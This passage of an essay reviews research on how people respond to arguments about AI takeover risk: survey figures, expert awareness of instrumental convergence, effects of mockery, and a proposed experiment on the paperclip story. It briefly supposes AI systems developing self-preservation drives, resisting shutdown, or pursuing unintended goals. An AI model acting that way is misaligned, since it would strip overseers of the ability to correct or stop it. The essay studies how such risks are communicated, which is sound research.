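AI Impacts found a similar pattern. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand raised estimates of disaster more than arguments about dangerous new agents, such as AI as a second intelligent species. About 45 people read each argument, so the order could change in a repeat. The argument that experts are worried was the least effective, which is consistent with the conservatives' reaction to Musk, Altman and Amodei. One reader suggested that participants with higher estimates had simply moved down towards the 5 per cent that the text gave as an example of what experts believe.

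People who reject the warning don't necessarily find it unbelievable, so a more plausible takeover story wouldn't answer all their objections. In 2023, 59 per cent of Americans agreed with a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and 26 per cent disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that the most common reason, given by 36 per cent of those who disagreed, was that other things mattered more, especially climate change.

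Specialists don't agree on a route either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 of them chose the three kinds of harm, out of 24, that worried them most for the years to 2030. Only 26.8 per cent chose the most common answer, weapons and cyberattacks. Random choices would have given each kind of harm 12.5 per cent.

### What AI experts have heard of

Many of the stories illustrate instrumental convergence, a term that many people who build AI don't know. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students. Only 21 per cent knew the term well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name. The abstract gives the 21 per cent as the share who had "heard of" it, which makes the term seem less well known than it was.

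Fifty-one per cent agreed with something like the claim, that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, so at least one in seven must have agreed while hardly knowing the term. They might have worked the idea out for themselves or been thinking of fictional AIs such as Skynet.

Experts who knew the term were somewhat less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but people who already worry about these risks could equally be more likely to read about them. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from the fellowship that paid for the survey, and only about one in ten people invited took part.

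The survey included an experiment that could help decide between these explanations. Participants read one of four randomly assigned texts: a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, an older essay by Bill Joy on dangerous technologies, a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. None of the texts clearly changed anyone's views. Readers found Russell's argument the most convincing, and one participant complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Only 87 people reached the experiment, about 22 for each text, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result doesn't support the hope that a good short text would persuade experts.

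### Being laughed at

Nobody seems to have tested how jokes about paperclips or Terminators affect belief in AI risk. Research on other subjects suggests that ridicule influences people who see it aimed at someone else. In 2000, Leslie Janes and James Olson showed people videos with jokes at somebody else's expense, at the joker's own expense, or at nobody's. Those who saw someone else mocked became more afraid of failure and conformed more to what they thought others believed.

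If that carries over, mockery would silence people who already half believe the warning before it persuaded anyone that the warning was false. The effect may be small, though. In 2018, Jörg Matthes and colleagues combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found that people were more willing to voice a political opinion when they thought others shared it, but the correlation was only 0.10.

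Sober rebuttals may do more damage than mockery. In its first round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate of disaster, often after calling the argument fairly compelling, and 7 raised it. When the researchers removed the counterarguments, estimates went up on the whole. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that telling a story with an obvious flaw could backfire. An audience that hears the diamondoid bacteria story and then a chemist's rebuttal could end up less concerned than if it had heard neither.

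### The paperclips or the point

No published study appears to have tested whether people who hear the paperclip story remember its general claim or only the paperclips. One participant in the interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the stories in books by Bostrom and Max Tegmark make the subject "a very easy thing to talk about", but that comment is about attention rather than what people remember.

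Research on teaching gives some reason for concern. In 1998 Shannon Harp and Richard Mayer had students read an explanation of how lightning forms. Students whose version included lively passages about people struck by lightning remembered fewer of the main ideas. Narayankripa Sundararajan and Olusola Adesope combined 58 studies of this kind in 2020 and found that interesting but irrelevant details reduced learning by about a third of a standard deviation, which would move an average reader down to about the 37th percentile. The paperclips are relevant because they are an instance of the claim, but the factory and the customer with the foolish order are closer to the irrelevant details in these studies.

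An experiment could settle much of this. It would assign people at random to one of five texts of equal length:

- the factory version of the paperclip story;
- the training version, in which nobody asks for paperclips;
- three very short stories with different objects, say paperclips, smiling faces and giant clocks;
- the general claim with no story;
- an article on an unrelated subject.

Participants would explain in their own words what the text was about, right after reading it and again a month later. Markers who didn't know which text a person had read would score each answer separately for the text's details and its claim. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) also used a free writing task, to see whether readers picked up human-like language about AI.

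Participants would also read about a new case, in which a company is training an AI to cure a disease, and say what might go wrong. Someone who remembers only the paperclip story might answer that nobody should ask for too many cures, while someone who remembers the claim behind it might say that the AI could resist being switched off or might have learned to pursue something other than cures. Separate questions would cover how likely participants think a takeover is and which laws they support. Before the second survey, half of each group would read a column mocking the paperclip story, to test whether mockery of the story lowers belief in the claim.

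Each group would need about 390 people at the end for the study to have a good chance of detecting a difference between 40 and 50 per cent of people stating the claim correctly. If a third dropped out during the month, the researchers would have to start with about 2,900 people, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for each of their three studies. The experiment would test the forum writer's claim that the constant use of a single example caused the paperclip muddle. If that claim is right, people who read three short stories should handle the new case better a month later than those who read about the factory.
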